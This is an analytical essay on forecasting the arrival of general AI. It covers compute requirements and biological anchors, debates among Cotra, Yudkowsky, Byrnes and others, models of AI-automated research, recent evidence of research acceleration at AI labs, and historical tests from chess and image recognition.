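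Some important advances in language models don't fit the measure either. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, lists several that he doesn't think anyone can quantify as efficiency, including training on human feedback, long reasoning before an answer, and the ability to handle images.

Describing every new idea as a gain in efficiency doesn't help a forecaster when, as with backpropagation, the alternative was never practical. Alexander's 2022 review gives the example of a program that plays Go by searching every possible sequence of moves. It would need far more compute than exists in the world, but it would work, so in a sense all later Go programs only do the same thing with less compute. He compared this to a Victorian scientist saying that people could already reach space by standing a ship on its end and climbing it, so space travel only requires more efficient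 ships.

### Yudkowsky's critique

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacked Cotra's report and its predecessors in a long imaginary dialogue. Yudkowsky, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), argued roughly as follows:

1. The date of general AI depends on the compute available, on how much people know about building minds, and on how much compute it takes at each level of knowledge.
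2. Only the first of these has a graph that anyone can extend.
3. Biology can't supply the compute requirement, because the first general AI will use computation very differently from a brain or from evolution.
4. A steady rate of improvement can't stand in for the growth of knowledge, because researchers replace old methods with new ones that use compute in other ways.
5. A forecast that relies on biology therefore says almost nothing about the date.

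Cotra's model has the structure described in the first premise, so the dispute is about the other four.

For the third, Yudkowsky used an analogy with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict general AI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that he would take a forecast based on energy seriously if AI got steadily better as it used more power, and if it had matched insects' abilities at about the power insects use. He thought something like this was true of computation. He also saw good reason to think human engineers could use computation at least as intelligently as evolution had. This is a fair answer to the claim that biology is irrelevant, but it supports only a rough upper limit on R.

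Yudkowsky's best evidence for the fourth premise came from applying the halving rate to past systems. If the requirement halves every two to three years, methods from before 2017 should match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with only about twice the compute. Methods from 2006 should play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo. He found neither believable. In 2006 hardly anyone could train a network with many layers, so there was no standard way to get better results from much more compute. The winning entry in a 2007 contest to predict film ratings averaged 107 separate models because a single larger one would not have helped.

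Later measurements support him on language models. Epoch AI reports that a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the advantage kept growing at that pace, it would be about 2,000-fold at 10^21 FLOP, roughly the compute that GPT-2 used. That is far more than twofold, though it relies on a long extrapolation and includes some improvements made after 2019.

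The main reply to the conclusion is that the report gives a limit rather than a date. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. Cotra had made the same point in the report, arguing that by the time anyone can afford the expensive route she described, somebody will plausibly have taken that route or a cheaper one. She expected her model to overstate the probability for very early dates, when data or testing might cause delays, and to understate it for dates like 2075, by which time people would probably have found an entirely different path.

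Yudkowsky answered that a route needing a huge amount of compute sets an upper limit on the requirement only if it works. He suspected that a GPT-style network of the size Cotra had in mind would stop improving not far beyond the level of GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to the existing design was a strong contender for reaching general AI. The central disagreement is whether any amount of compute would have been enough with the methods of 2020. Language models have since gone far beyond GPT-3, but they used new kinds of training as well as more compute, so their progress doesn't test Yudkowsky's prediction about the unchanged design.

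Yudkowsky also conceded that he had been inconsistent in calling Cotra's estimate meaningless and also predictably too late, since it can't easily be both. He separated the two claims and defended the second with his own view that researchers would find methods that needed less computing power long before 2050. Alexander concluded in 2026 that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected had appeared, but that Yudkowsky's broader reasoning had held up. General AI would come before the 2050s if existing methods improved quickly or if someone found better ones, and so far existing methods have been improving quickly.

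### Byrnes and the cheap paradigm

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, made the most extreme recent case that the computing requirement will fall suddenly. He argued in 2025 that language models will never become general AI, but that a different kind of algorithm will, using about a thousandth of the training compute that language models used in 2022.

He thinks the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, runs more or less the same learning algorithm everywhere, and that this algorithm is most of what makes people intelligent. Nobody knows how it works, but he argues that it must be fairly simple because the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome. Algorithms differ in how much compute they need to reach a given performance, so he sees no reason why a new one should need as much as language models do. Based on his views about what the brain computes,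 he guessed that one consumer graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch and run it at human speed.

The two figures are roughly consistent. Training the largest language models of 2022 took about 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, and a thousandth of that is 10^21 to 10^22. A card that performs 10^14 FLOP per second would need between four months and three years to do that much computation. But the estimate is low compared with Carlsmith's. Spread over thirty years of human experience, it comes to only 10^12 to 10^13 FLOP per second, which is at or below the bottom of Carlsmith's main range for the brain.

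Memory is an even tighter limit. If a network needs one weight for each of the brain's 10^14 or more synapses, and each weight takes one byte, the weights fill at least 100 terabytes, while a high-end consumer graphics card has about 32 gigabytes of memory. Byrnes's estimate can be right only if the useful content of a brain fits in about 1/3,000 of those 100 terabytes. That is possible, because many synapses may be redundant and language models that fit on such a card already recall more facts than any person. But nobody has shown that other human abilities can be compressed as much.

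Another objection is that the first working version of a new method is usually wasteful. Greenblatt, replying to Byrnes, expected developers to reach each ability first with a lot of compute and only later with a little. Byrnes thinks they would remove most of the waste early, while the method still looked unimpressive, because nobody wants to wait a year for a result that could take weeks. In his later essay on language models, he guessed that careful tuning can reduce the compute a hasty implementation needs by a factor of about 20. Even without that tuning, a first version would need only a few dozen cards.

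The cortex shows that an efficient algorithm exists, but not that people will find it soon. Critics pointed out that neuroscientists still haven't found it, even though their field is old. They also noted that several alternatives to the transformer perform about equally well, which could mean that most of the remaining gains come from scale. The similar performance could also mean that all these designs share a limitation, as Byrnes would expect.

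If Byrnes is right, compute is no longer an obstacle. Fivefold annual growth for six years after GPT-3 would put the largest training runs at about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly a million times what he thinks is necessary. General AI would then arrive when someone finds the missing idea, regardless of chip supply. Experiment compute would hardly matter either, since he thinks progress depends on people, rather than language models, doing research with toy models. But if language models reach general AI first, it won't matter for the arrival date that his approach needs less compute.

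### Finding the idea by brute search

At the opposite extreme, enough compute could replace the missing idea altogether. For example, simulated evolution could produce an intelligent system without anyone having to understand why it works. A computer generates many simple artificial creatures, tests how well each does in a simulated world, makes slightly altered copies of the most successful, and repeats this until something intelligent appears.

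The estimate of 10^41 FLOP for this search comes from multiplying three rough numbers. About 10^21 small animals, mostly like nematode worms, were alive at any one time. Each had a nervous system equivalent to about 10^4 FLOP per second, and evolution ran for around 10^16 seconds, or a few hundred million years. Larger animals are so rare that they hardly change the total.

The search could require much more computing power than this calculation suggests. The calculation leaves out the simulated world, and nobody knows how detailed that world would have to be. Evolution may also have been lucky to produce intelligence, since people could only find themselves on a planet where it had. However, engineers could reduce the computation needed by selecting directly for intelligence, which nature did not do. The search would also still require some ideas, because somebody has to design a world in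 which intelligence is an advantage.

From 5 × 10^27 FLOP, growth of fivefold a year would reach 10^41 FLOP in 19 years. But spending can't keep rising that fast. If spending stayed flat and chips improved by 49% a year, reaching 10^41 would take 77 years, and reaching 10^52, the top of the range, would take 140 years.

Yudkowsky used the same search to show how knowledge lowers R. He suggested that if the researchers of 1960 had been given an unlimited computer, evolving general AI would have been their least compute-intensive way to get it quickly, at about 10^43 operations. By his estimate, gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce errors, had since lowered the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude, and further ideas would move it towards the computation needed to run a single brain. He didn't trust these numbers, and offered them to people who insisted on using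 biology. Ten orders of magnitude in sixty years is an average of 0.17 a year, only slightly faster than Cotra's steady decline. Her rate could therefore be about right as a long-run average but give a badly wrong date for the next large drop.

### Both requirements on one diagram

A diagram can represent this problem, with compute (in orders of magnitude) on the horizontal axis and knowledge of how to build minds on the vertical axis. The world starts near the bottom left and moves up as people find ideas and to the right as compute grows. A boundary separates the combinations that are enough for general AI, above and to the right, from those that aren't.

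If general AI strictly requires both the idea and the compute, the boundary for reaching it is L-shaped on a graph with compute on the horizontal axis and knowledge on the vertical axis. The vertical line is at the compute threshold, and the horizontal line is at the level of knowledge that includes the missing idea. A world below the horizontal line can't reach general AI by adding compute alone. Byrnes thinks the world is in that position now, with far more compute than the threshold but without the idea.

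If compute and ideas can replace each other, the compute needed for general AI falls as knowledge grows, and more of either brings general AI closer. Even with almost no knowledge, the requirement is finite, because it is the compute needed to simulate evolution. In Cotra's model, the requirement falls smoothly. If it falls in sudden drops instead, a developer who is far from the next drop has to choose between waiting for an idea and buying several orders of magnitude more compute.

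If the slope begins only at 10^41 FLOP, people will face the same situation for decades as they would under an L-shaped curve. The range that matters for a forecast is about 10^28 to 10^33 FLOP, just above today's largest training runs. Cotra's short-horizon estimates fall within this range, and the long-horizon estimates lie above it.

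## Computing power used to run AI researchers

In the models so far, people do the research and compute pays for their experiments. Laboratories now also spend compute on AI systems that do part of the research themselves, such as writing code, starting experiments and finding out why one failed. More compute then raises the discovery hazard in two ways, by allowing more experiments and by adding labour. The earlier formula needs one more factor:

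λ(t) = λ₀ × (E(t) / E₀)^β × (L(t) / L₀)^δ.

E is experiment compute, as before. L is total research labour, human and AI, and the hazard rises by roughly δ% when L grows by 1%.

This example extends the one about cheaper experiments. Its inputs are again invented, so it is an illustration and not a forecast. The hazard is 3% a year today, β and δ are both 0.2, and compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year. The number of human researchers stays the same. Today, AI systems do a tenth as much research as the human researchers, and the amount they do grows tenfold a year. Half an order of magnitude of that growth comes from extra compute, and the other half from software that lets each system run on less compute.

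| What AI labour can add | Median wait for the idea if compute keeps growing | Median wait if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.0 years | 23.1 years |
| At most a doubling of the hazard | 5.9 years | 13.3 years |
| No limit | 4.7 years | 9.7 years |

A freeze on compute slows progress less when AI systems do research, because better software lets the same computers do more research work. The middle row represents tools that do much of the work and leave the rest to people. If people still have to do half the work, instant help with the other half can at most double the pace.

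The bottom row assumes that AI systems can do every part of research without the missing idea, which may be impossible. If existing systems cannot form new concepts, or learn from months of experience, AI labour may not get past the middle row until someone finds the idea by other means.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a detailed model of this feedback that predicts when AI will reach a series of milestones. One is an Automated Coder, which can replace a leading company's entire coding staff. Another is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which can replace its human researchers as well. A later milestone is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is a higher standard than general AI, since most people aren't top experts.

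The model works as a loop:

1. The forecaster supplies estimates of how fast the leading project's compute and human workforce will grow.
2. AI systems take over more of the coding, so the project can set up experiments faster. This helps less and less as experiment compute runs short.
3. AI systems also improve at what the model calls research taste, which means choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable.
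4. The combined research effort makes AI software more efficient, with diminishing returns.
5. More efficient software and more training compute give more effective compute. This produces AI systems that are better at coding and research, and the loop starts again.

A simple formula for the fourth step is

growth rate of S = k × R / S^φ.

S is the efficiency of the software, R is research effort, k is a constant, and φ measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Suppose AI permanently doubles R. Software improves twice as fast at first, but it also reaches the harder problems sooner, so the growth rate gradually falls back to what it would have been, leaving software permanently ahead of where it would otherwise be.

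In the group's earlier model, published with its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, a lasting doubling of effort implicitly doubled the growth rate forever. With one forecaster's median settings, the new model's date for a Superhuman Coder, a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, was about five years later than the old model's. About two of those years came from correcting this mistake and from lower estimates of how much AI was already helping. Another year came from adding experiment compute, since the old model had included only labour.

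Whether the loop speeds up by itself depends on how much research improves as software gets better. If R grows in proportion to S^θ, each doubling of S takes 2^(φ−θ) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if θ is larger than φ. The AI Futures Project calculates a similar ratio of successive doubling times for the speed-up that AI gives to research once AI does all of it, counting only improvements in taste. The ratio was about 0.7 in the old model and is 1.2 in the new model's median case, although it is below one in 38% of the new model's simulations. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take 3.2 years at a ratio of 0.7 and 26 years at 1.2. Growing compute and better coding would shorten both times.

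The model also requires an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder takes. The first version extrapolated METR's time horizons, but nobody knows how long a task an AI has to complete before it can replace a whole coding staff. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added two methods, one based on revenue and one on how much AI already speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo guessed in August 2026 that programmers were working 2 times as fast with AI, that the gain (this multiple minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to working 20 times as fast. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The full model gave a somewhat earlier date, and Kokotajlo's own median after further adjustments was November 2027.

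### Whether the model includes a missing idea

The AI Futures Model has no separate date for the discovery of a missing idea. It extrapolates trends that already contain many past improvements, including large ones, and assumes that research will keep supplying enough new ones. It doesn't include the possibility that general AI will never arrive without a particular idea but will arrive soon once that idea is found. Kokotajlo considered treating new paradigms as "a % chance per year of changing the slope", which is essentially a discovery hazard, but he raised this as a question about how to extrapolate the trend.

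The forecasters adjust for such omissions by judgment. In December 2025, Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that there would still be no general AI in 2050. This is a reasonable way to express doubt about a trend, but it doesn't show how the probability would change if, for example, compute stopped growing while people kept looking for the missing idea.

Kokotajlo also argued that a missing idea might not delay general AI much. He thought much larger versions of existing systems could plausibly automate AI research even if they lacked continual learning and data efficiency, the two gaps he took seriously. Very large stores of notes, frequent retraining and lessons pooled from all the working copies might make up for what each copy lacks. He expected the missing paradigm shifts to follow soon after research accelerated.

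On this view there are two compute thresholds, one for automating research and one for general AI. Existing methods reach the first, the automated researchers find the missing idea, and general AI comes last. When the idea is found then depends mainly on when research is automated. If existing methods can't automate the difficult part of research at any affordable scale, this sequence never starts, and human researchers with good tools continue the search.

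He expected an especially sudden change if general AI comes late, because a lot of compute will have accumulated by then and the first working methods will leave room for improvement. His argument is close to Sandberg's about overhang, but adds automated research as a reason for the speed.

### Two earlier models of the same feedback

According to the AI Futures Project, Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model and Epoch AI's GATE model both take the compute requirement for general AI from the biological anchors. They split research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and estimate how much more effective compute it takes to go from automating 20% of the tasks to automating all of them. The share of tasks AI can do, the compute for experiments, and the compute for running AI workers together determine the research effort at each moment.

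With his preferred settings, Davidson's model predicted general AI in 2040. Both compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and newer data moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. With its median settings, GATE predicts 2034.

Davidson's model and GATE both include hardware research, which the AI Futures Model leaves out. But the AI Futures Model separates coding from research taste, so it can represent a period in which AI writes nearly all the code while people still decide what is worth testing. That separation is more useful than including hardware research for forecasting when a missing idea will be found. The requirement that Davidson's model and GATE share has the same weakness as the biological anchors, because it assumes that a large enough version of a known kind of system would work.

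### How much research AI systems do

The best public figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). It reports that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days per day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top 10% of users used more than $7,000.

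These are measures of input, so an agent that works all day on a dead end counts as much as one that finds an important bug. OpenAI therefore also used an AI system to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, leaving out unclear outcomes, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports its main results:

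| Type of task | Completed without human help in October 2026 | In March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 46% | 23% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 35% | 13% |

Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

Doubling the success rate on single tasks can more than double the success rate on a whole project. Suppose a project consists of five tasks in a row, each taking a person two to four hours, and a failure in any of them ruins the project. If failures are independent, an agent with a 23% success rate on each task would finish the project unaided about once in 1,550 attempts, and one with a 46% success rate about once in 49. However, researchers choose which tasks to hand over. If they learned between March and October to avoid tasks where agents fail,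 some of the improvement came from their choice of tasks.

The September post also reports that, over the preceding six months, more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. In August, researchers who ran experiments averaged more of them than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI's compute had also grown a great deal, so it's unclear how much the agents contributed. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still regarded people as central to AI development in November.

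*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) also answers "No", based on early evidence from InnovationEval, a new evaluation by Epoch AI.

### The break in OpenAI's training record

If AI labour is already speeding up research, the speedup should be visible in the results. In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The usual measure is log-perplexity, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the words that come next.

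In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the record for METR. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines with a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast.

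That change is striking, but several explanations for it don't involve AIs doing research. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) proposed one based on ordinary human work. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In this explanation, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied everything its researchers had learned meanwhile, and then trained larger models on the compute it had accumulated. This would be a small-scale example of the overhang described earlier.

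The record fits that account quite well. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that the test sample is small.

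If the fast decline comes from a backlog of human ideas, it should slow once OpenAI has applied them all. If it comes from AI labour, it should continue or get steeper as the agents improve. There is less than a year of data after the break, which is too little to tell which explanation is right.

Pretraining is also only part of what makes a system capable. GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models, had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 and 149 respectively. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes and failures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) stresses that pretraining loss doesn't measure this second stage at all. Measuring AI progress by pretraining loss would have made it look much slower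 than it was between 2022 and early 2026, and the seven-fold acceleration may overstate the recent change for the same reason.

### A faster pace at Anthropic

In a separate assessment, also from November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

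In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model had given that less than a 4% chance by November. When the forecasters kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. All the forecasters now expected the milestone in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would exist before 2028.

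Filtering the simulations like this is legitimate if the model has the right structure and only its settings were wrong. But when an event happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, there is reason to doubt the structure too. The surviving simulations all have unusually strong feedback, because in the model only strong feedback produces such a speed-up. If something outside the model caused the speed-up, the filter has selected the wrong simulations, and February 2027 is too early.

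Reinforcement learning is one possible explanation for the faster progress. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun in 2024, compares each company's models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. AI agents were too weak then to have caused this. Anthropic's rate also roughly doubled, but only in late 2025. If AI labour had caused a further acceleration on top of the one from reasoning, at least one of the two companies should have doubled its pace twice, and neither has. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

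That is a serious objection to METR's 80%, though the data are sparse and two causes can produce jumps of similar size. Anthropic also redacted parts of the assessment, which makes the objection harder to judge.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separated the feedback into three links: better AI adds research labour, more labour adds research effort, and more effort improves AI. He thought the evidence strengthened the first link a great deal and the other two slightly. The evidence on the second link was that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed although its training compute was growing no faster than before. This counts against the view that extra labour is almost useless without extra compute, but it doesn't rule out a limit at several times the present pace, which he considered more plausible. He also noted that anyone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up should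 conclude that ordinary research produces more progress than people thought, unless hiring or the growth of experiment compute also sped up.

The forecasts have changed a lot in response to such evidence. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median date for general AI was about 2070 in 2018, 2027 by the end of 2022, and December 2030 in January 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April his date for the Automated Coder had moved more than a year earlier, mainly because agents were improving faster than he had expected. Even a detailed model doesn't produce stable forecasts when its most important inputs are recent measurements of something that changes every few months.

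### Carrying out ideas and finding them

Most of this evidence concerns the kind of progress laboratories already make, and much of that progress doesn't depend on large ideas. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published recipe for building language models and one public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The experiment was small, so it would miss improvements that help only at larger scale, and it covered only pretraining.

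If most of the gains come from better data, AI agents could speed up progress considerably by doing more of the same work. Filtering text, fixing code and watching training runs take a lot of labour, which agents can increasingly supply. But more of this work doesn't necessarily raise the chance of finding an idea that current methods lack. Forecasters should therefore be careful about applying a measured speed-up, such as Anthropic's, to the discovery hazard. δ could be close to zero for a missing idea even when it is large for everything else.

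The best evidence that AI can find ideas comes from mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the forum user djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, so the pace was at least 68 times as fast as before. The AI results were not mainly counterexamples, which a computer can often find by trying many cases. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the previous decade.

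If the missing idea were like a typical problem on that list, it would have a 32% chance of being found every six months, and the median wait would be about 11 months. This is only an illustration, and probably too optimistic even for mathematics, because the 68 remaining problems are likely to be harder than the 32 that were solved. In October, OpenAI published solutions or progress on 372 problems, about one in eleven of the roughly 4,000 it had given an unreleased model. A method that succeeds that often will transform a subject with thousands of open problems, but it gives less reason to expect an answer to any particular one.

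### Byrnes and the Riemann hypothesis

In 2025, Steven Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis as his example of an idea that money might not buy. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function tied to how the prime numbers are spread out. It went unproven for more than 160 years, despite a million-dollar prize offered since 2000, until AI helped to produce a proof in November 2026.

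After the proof, his example no longer supports his claim. Offering people a prize hadn't produced the idea, but paying for enough compute to train and run AI systems helped to find it. This also weakens the general claim that a sufficiently deep conceptual problem must wait for the right person. Anyone who doubted that language models could contribute to a new learning algorithm because they only rearrange known ideas should now be less sure.

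The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't refute Byrnes's main argument, that general AI needs a different kind of algorithm. A system can prove a famous theorem and still be unable to learn a new job over a year. When others suggested that language models would find the new algorithm themselves, Byrnes replied that they are research tools like any other. They save researchers time, but he saw no reason to treat them as replacements for researchers. In the worked example at the start of this section, his view corresponds to the middle row of the table, where the tools raise the hazard by a limited factor. Given the proof, that limit must be fairly high, at least for problems that resemble mathematics.

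Success is harder to define and check in the search for a new learning paradigm than in mathematics. A mathematical conjecture specifies exactly what would count as a solution. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation and near certainty, so an AI system can make thousands of attempts, discard the failures without human help and learn from the rest. Nobody has stated precisely what a theory of human-like learning would have to satisfy. A candidate algorithm can fail because the idea is wrong, because of a bug, or because it needs more training.

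This is a difference of degree, because AI research has measurable goals too. For example, researchers could ask for an algorithm that learns a set of unfamiliar games with as little practice as a person needs, and score every candidate automatically. How well that would work depends on how much computing power a serious test takes.

Byrnes thinks the new algorithm would need only about 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP for a complete training run. At the price Greenblatt gave in 2025, about $200,000 for 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a run would cost between $700 and $7,000, so a million dollars would buy between 150 and 1,500 complete tests. Automated researchers need cheap tests, so if Byrnes is right about the compute, his other main claim, that AI systems can't help much with the search, becomes harder to believe.

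He could answer that a low-compute test is useful only if it can distinguish a nearly correct algorithm from a hopeless one. If the brain's method works only when several parts are in place, almost every candidate will score badly, and an automated researcher won't be able to tell from the scores what to try next. Somebody then has to understand the parts separately, as a neuroscientist would, before testing them together. AI systems have found long proofs in mathematics, where one missing step also makes the whole proof fail, but they had centuries of correct proofs to learn from, and there is no such collection of new learning paradigms.

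Laboratories also have to assign their AI researchers to search for the missing idea. The agents at OpenAI mostly write code for the methods the company already uses, because improvements to those methods produce results within months. In the worked example, if only 1% of AI labour goes to alternatives, the growth of AI labour affects the search two years later than it otherwise would.

### Patel and Erdil

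Informed people still draw opposite conclusions from this evidence. Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that he had changed his mind and now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026) lists this among the forecasts that people revised after METR's assessment of Anthropic, but a major reason for his revision was the speed of progress in mathematics. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, similarly thinks that a burst of discoveries in training algorithms could come as soon as 2027, with AI contributing.

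The inference from mathematics to AI research is strongest for improvements that a laboratory can score quickly, such as a training method that lowers the loss of a small model. It is weaker where researchers need large experiments, since AI can do mathematics without them. It is weakest for ideas whose value wouldn't show up in a score.

In a debate on November 27, 2026, Ege Erdil, a researcher who has long argued that AI progress needs more than extra research labour, gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

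These two numbers don't fit a constant hazard. A 20% chance in just over two years implies about 11% a year, which would put the median in 2033. The milestones differ slightly, but an explosion of that kind would presumably lead to full automation quickly, so most of the difference must come from a falling hazard. A forecaster who is unsure how strong the feedback is would be expected to have a falling hazard. If the feedback is strong, AI researchers should transform the field within a few years. Each year they don't is evidence that experiments, or ideas that AI systems can't supply, are holding them back.

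## Whether past advances waited for ideas or for computing

Patel and Erdil's disagreement is partly about what holds AI back. Researchers can directly investigate what held back past advances by running methods on computers from a different period.

### Two tests

The first test runs new methods on old machines. If a program from 2020 succeeds on a computer from 1995, the hardware was good enough in 1995 and people were waiting for the idea. The second test runs old methods on new machines, such as a 1995 program on a 2020 computer. If the program succeeds, the idea was already good enough in 1995 but needed more computing power.

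If both tests succeed, either better ideas or more computing would have been enough, and which came last depends on the route people happened to take. If both fail, the advance required both better ideas and more computing. It then helps to compare the date of the idea with the date of the oldest machine that can run the new method.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed running both tests on chess programs in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), and offered up to $10,000 for a clean result. The two tests can give very different estimates of software progress, because programmers write for the machines they have. In his example, a new program beats an old one using 1% of the old computer's power, but the old program needs 10,000 times the new computer's power to compete. In that case, part of the apparent software progress is adaptation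 to bigger computers.

### Chess

Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer with 480 chips built specially for chess, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, tested whether beating Kasparov required that much hardware. Hippke limited how many positions Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, could examine, and worked out which old computers could have examined as many. Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of about 2850 at the speed of an ordinary desktop computer from 1994.

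Hippke repeated the comparison a year later in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, using measured speeds of Stockfish on old processors, and the date moved to 1997. The best PC programs of the day reached that level only in about 2006, nearly a decade after the hardware was fast enough. The date is uncertain, and Hippke's figures would allow an earlier one. A 1995 Pentium could examine about 140,000 positions in the 22.5 seconds per move that the rating list allows, and Stockfish scored above 2950 with that many.

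In the second test, Rebel 6, an old program from a series among the strongest of its time, lost all 1,000 games against a modern Stockfish, so the gap in strength was too large to measure. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke therefore compared Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much compute to play equally well. Good home processors had become only eight times faster in those eight years. That speedup closed 30% to 50% of the gap in ratings. At that pace, faster hardware would have closed the whole gap in about 13 years.

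In chess, then, ideas and compute could substitute for each other. Programs that search through possible moves had existed since the 1950s, and Deep Blue won with methods that were simple by modern standards, so its win had to wait for enough compute. Winning on a PC had to wait for better programs.

However, a computer that can run a program may be far too slow to develop it on. Stockfish's developers test their changes by playing thousands of fast games. A batch of games that takes a good 2021 processor an hour would have taken a 1995 Pentium more than a year at the same search depth. Neural-network programs are a clearer case. Leela Chess Zero plays at a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium from the 1990s, but nobody could have trained its network on one.

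### Image recognition

A convolutional network applies the same small filters to every part of an image, so it can recognise a shape wherever it appears. Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022), dates the first deep one to 1979. Schmidhuber helped to develop the field and acknowledges that some people think participants shouldn't write histories. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a convolutional network with backpropagation to read handwritten digits. It had about 10,000 weights and learned from about 7,300 examples in three days on a workstation.

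AlexNet was the same kind of network on a much larger scale. It had 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million photographs in under a week on two graphics cards. In 2012 it won the contest based on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, with an error rate of 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up.

Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, roughly eight million times as much as training LeCun's 1989 network. The same training would have taken about 60,000 years on LeCun's workstation and about eight years on one of the fastest supercomputers of 1989, so the new method was impractical on the computers of that time.

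Old methods worked well once computers were faster. In 2010, Schmidhuber's group trained ordinary networks on a graphics card with plain backpropagation and set a record on a standard test of handwritten digits. AlexNet did use some newer techniques. A simpler function for the artificial neurons made a small test network learn six times faster, and another technique reduced AlexNet's tendency to memorise its training examples. AlexNet would have been less accurate without them, but its lead was so large that a plainer network would probably have won within a few years.

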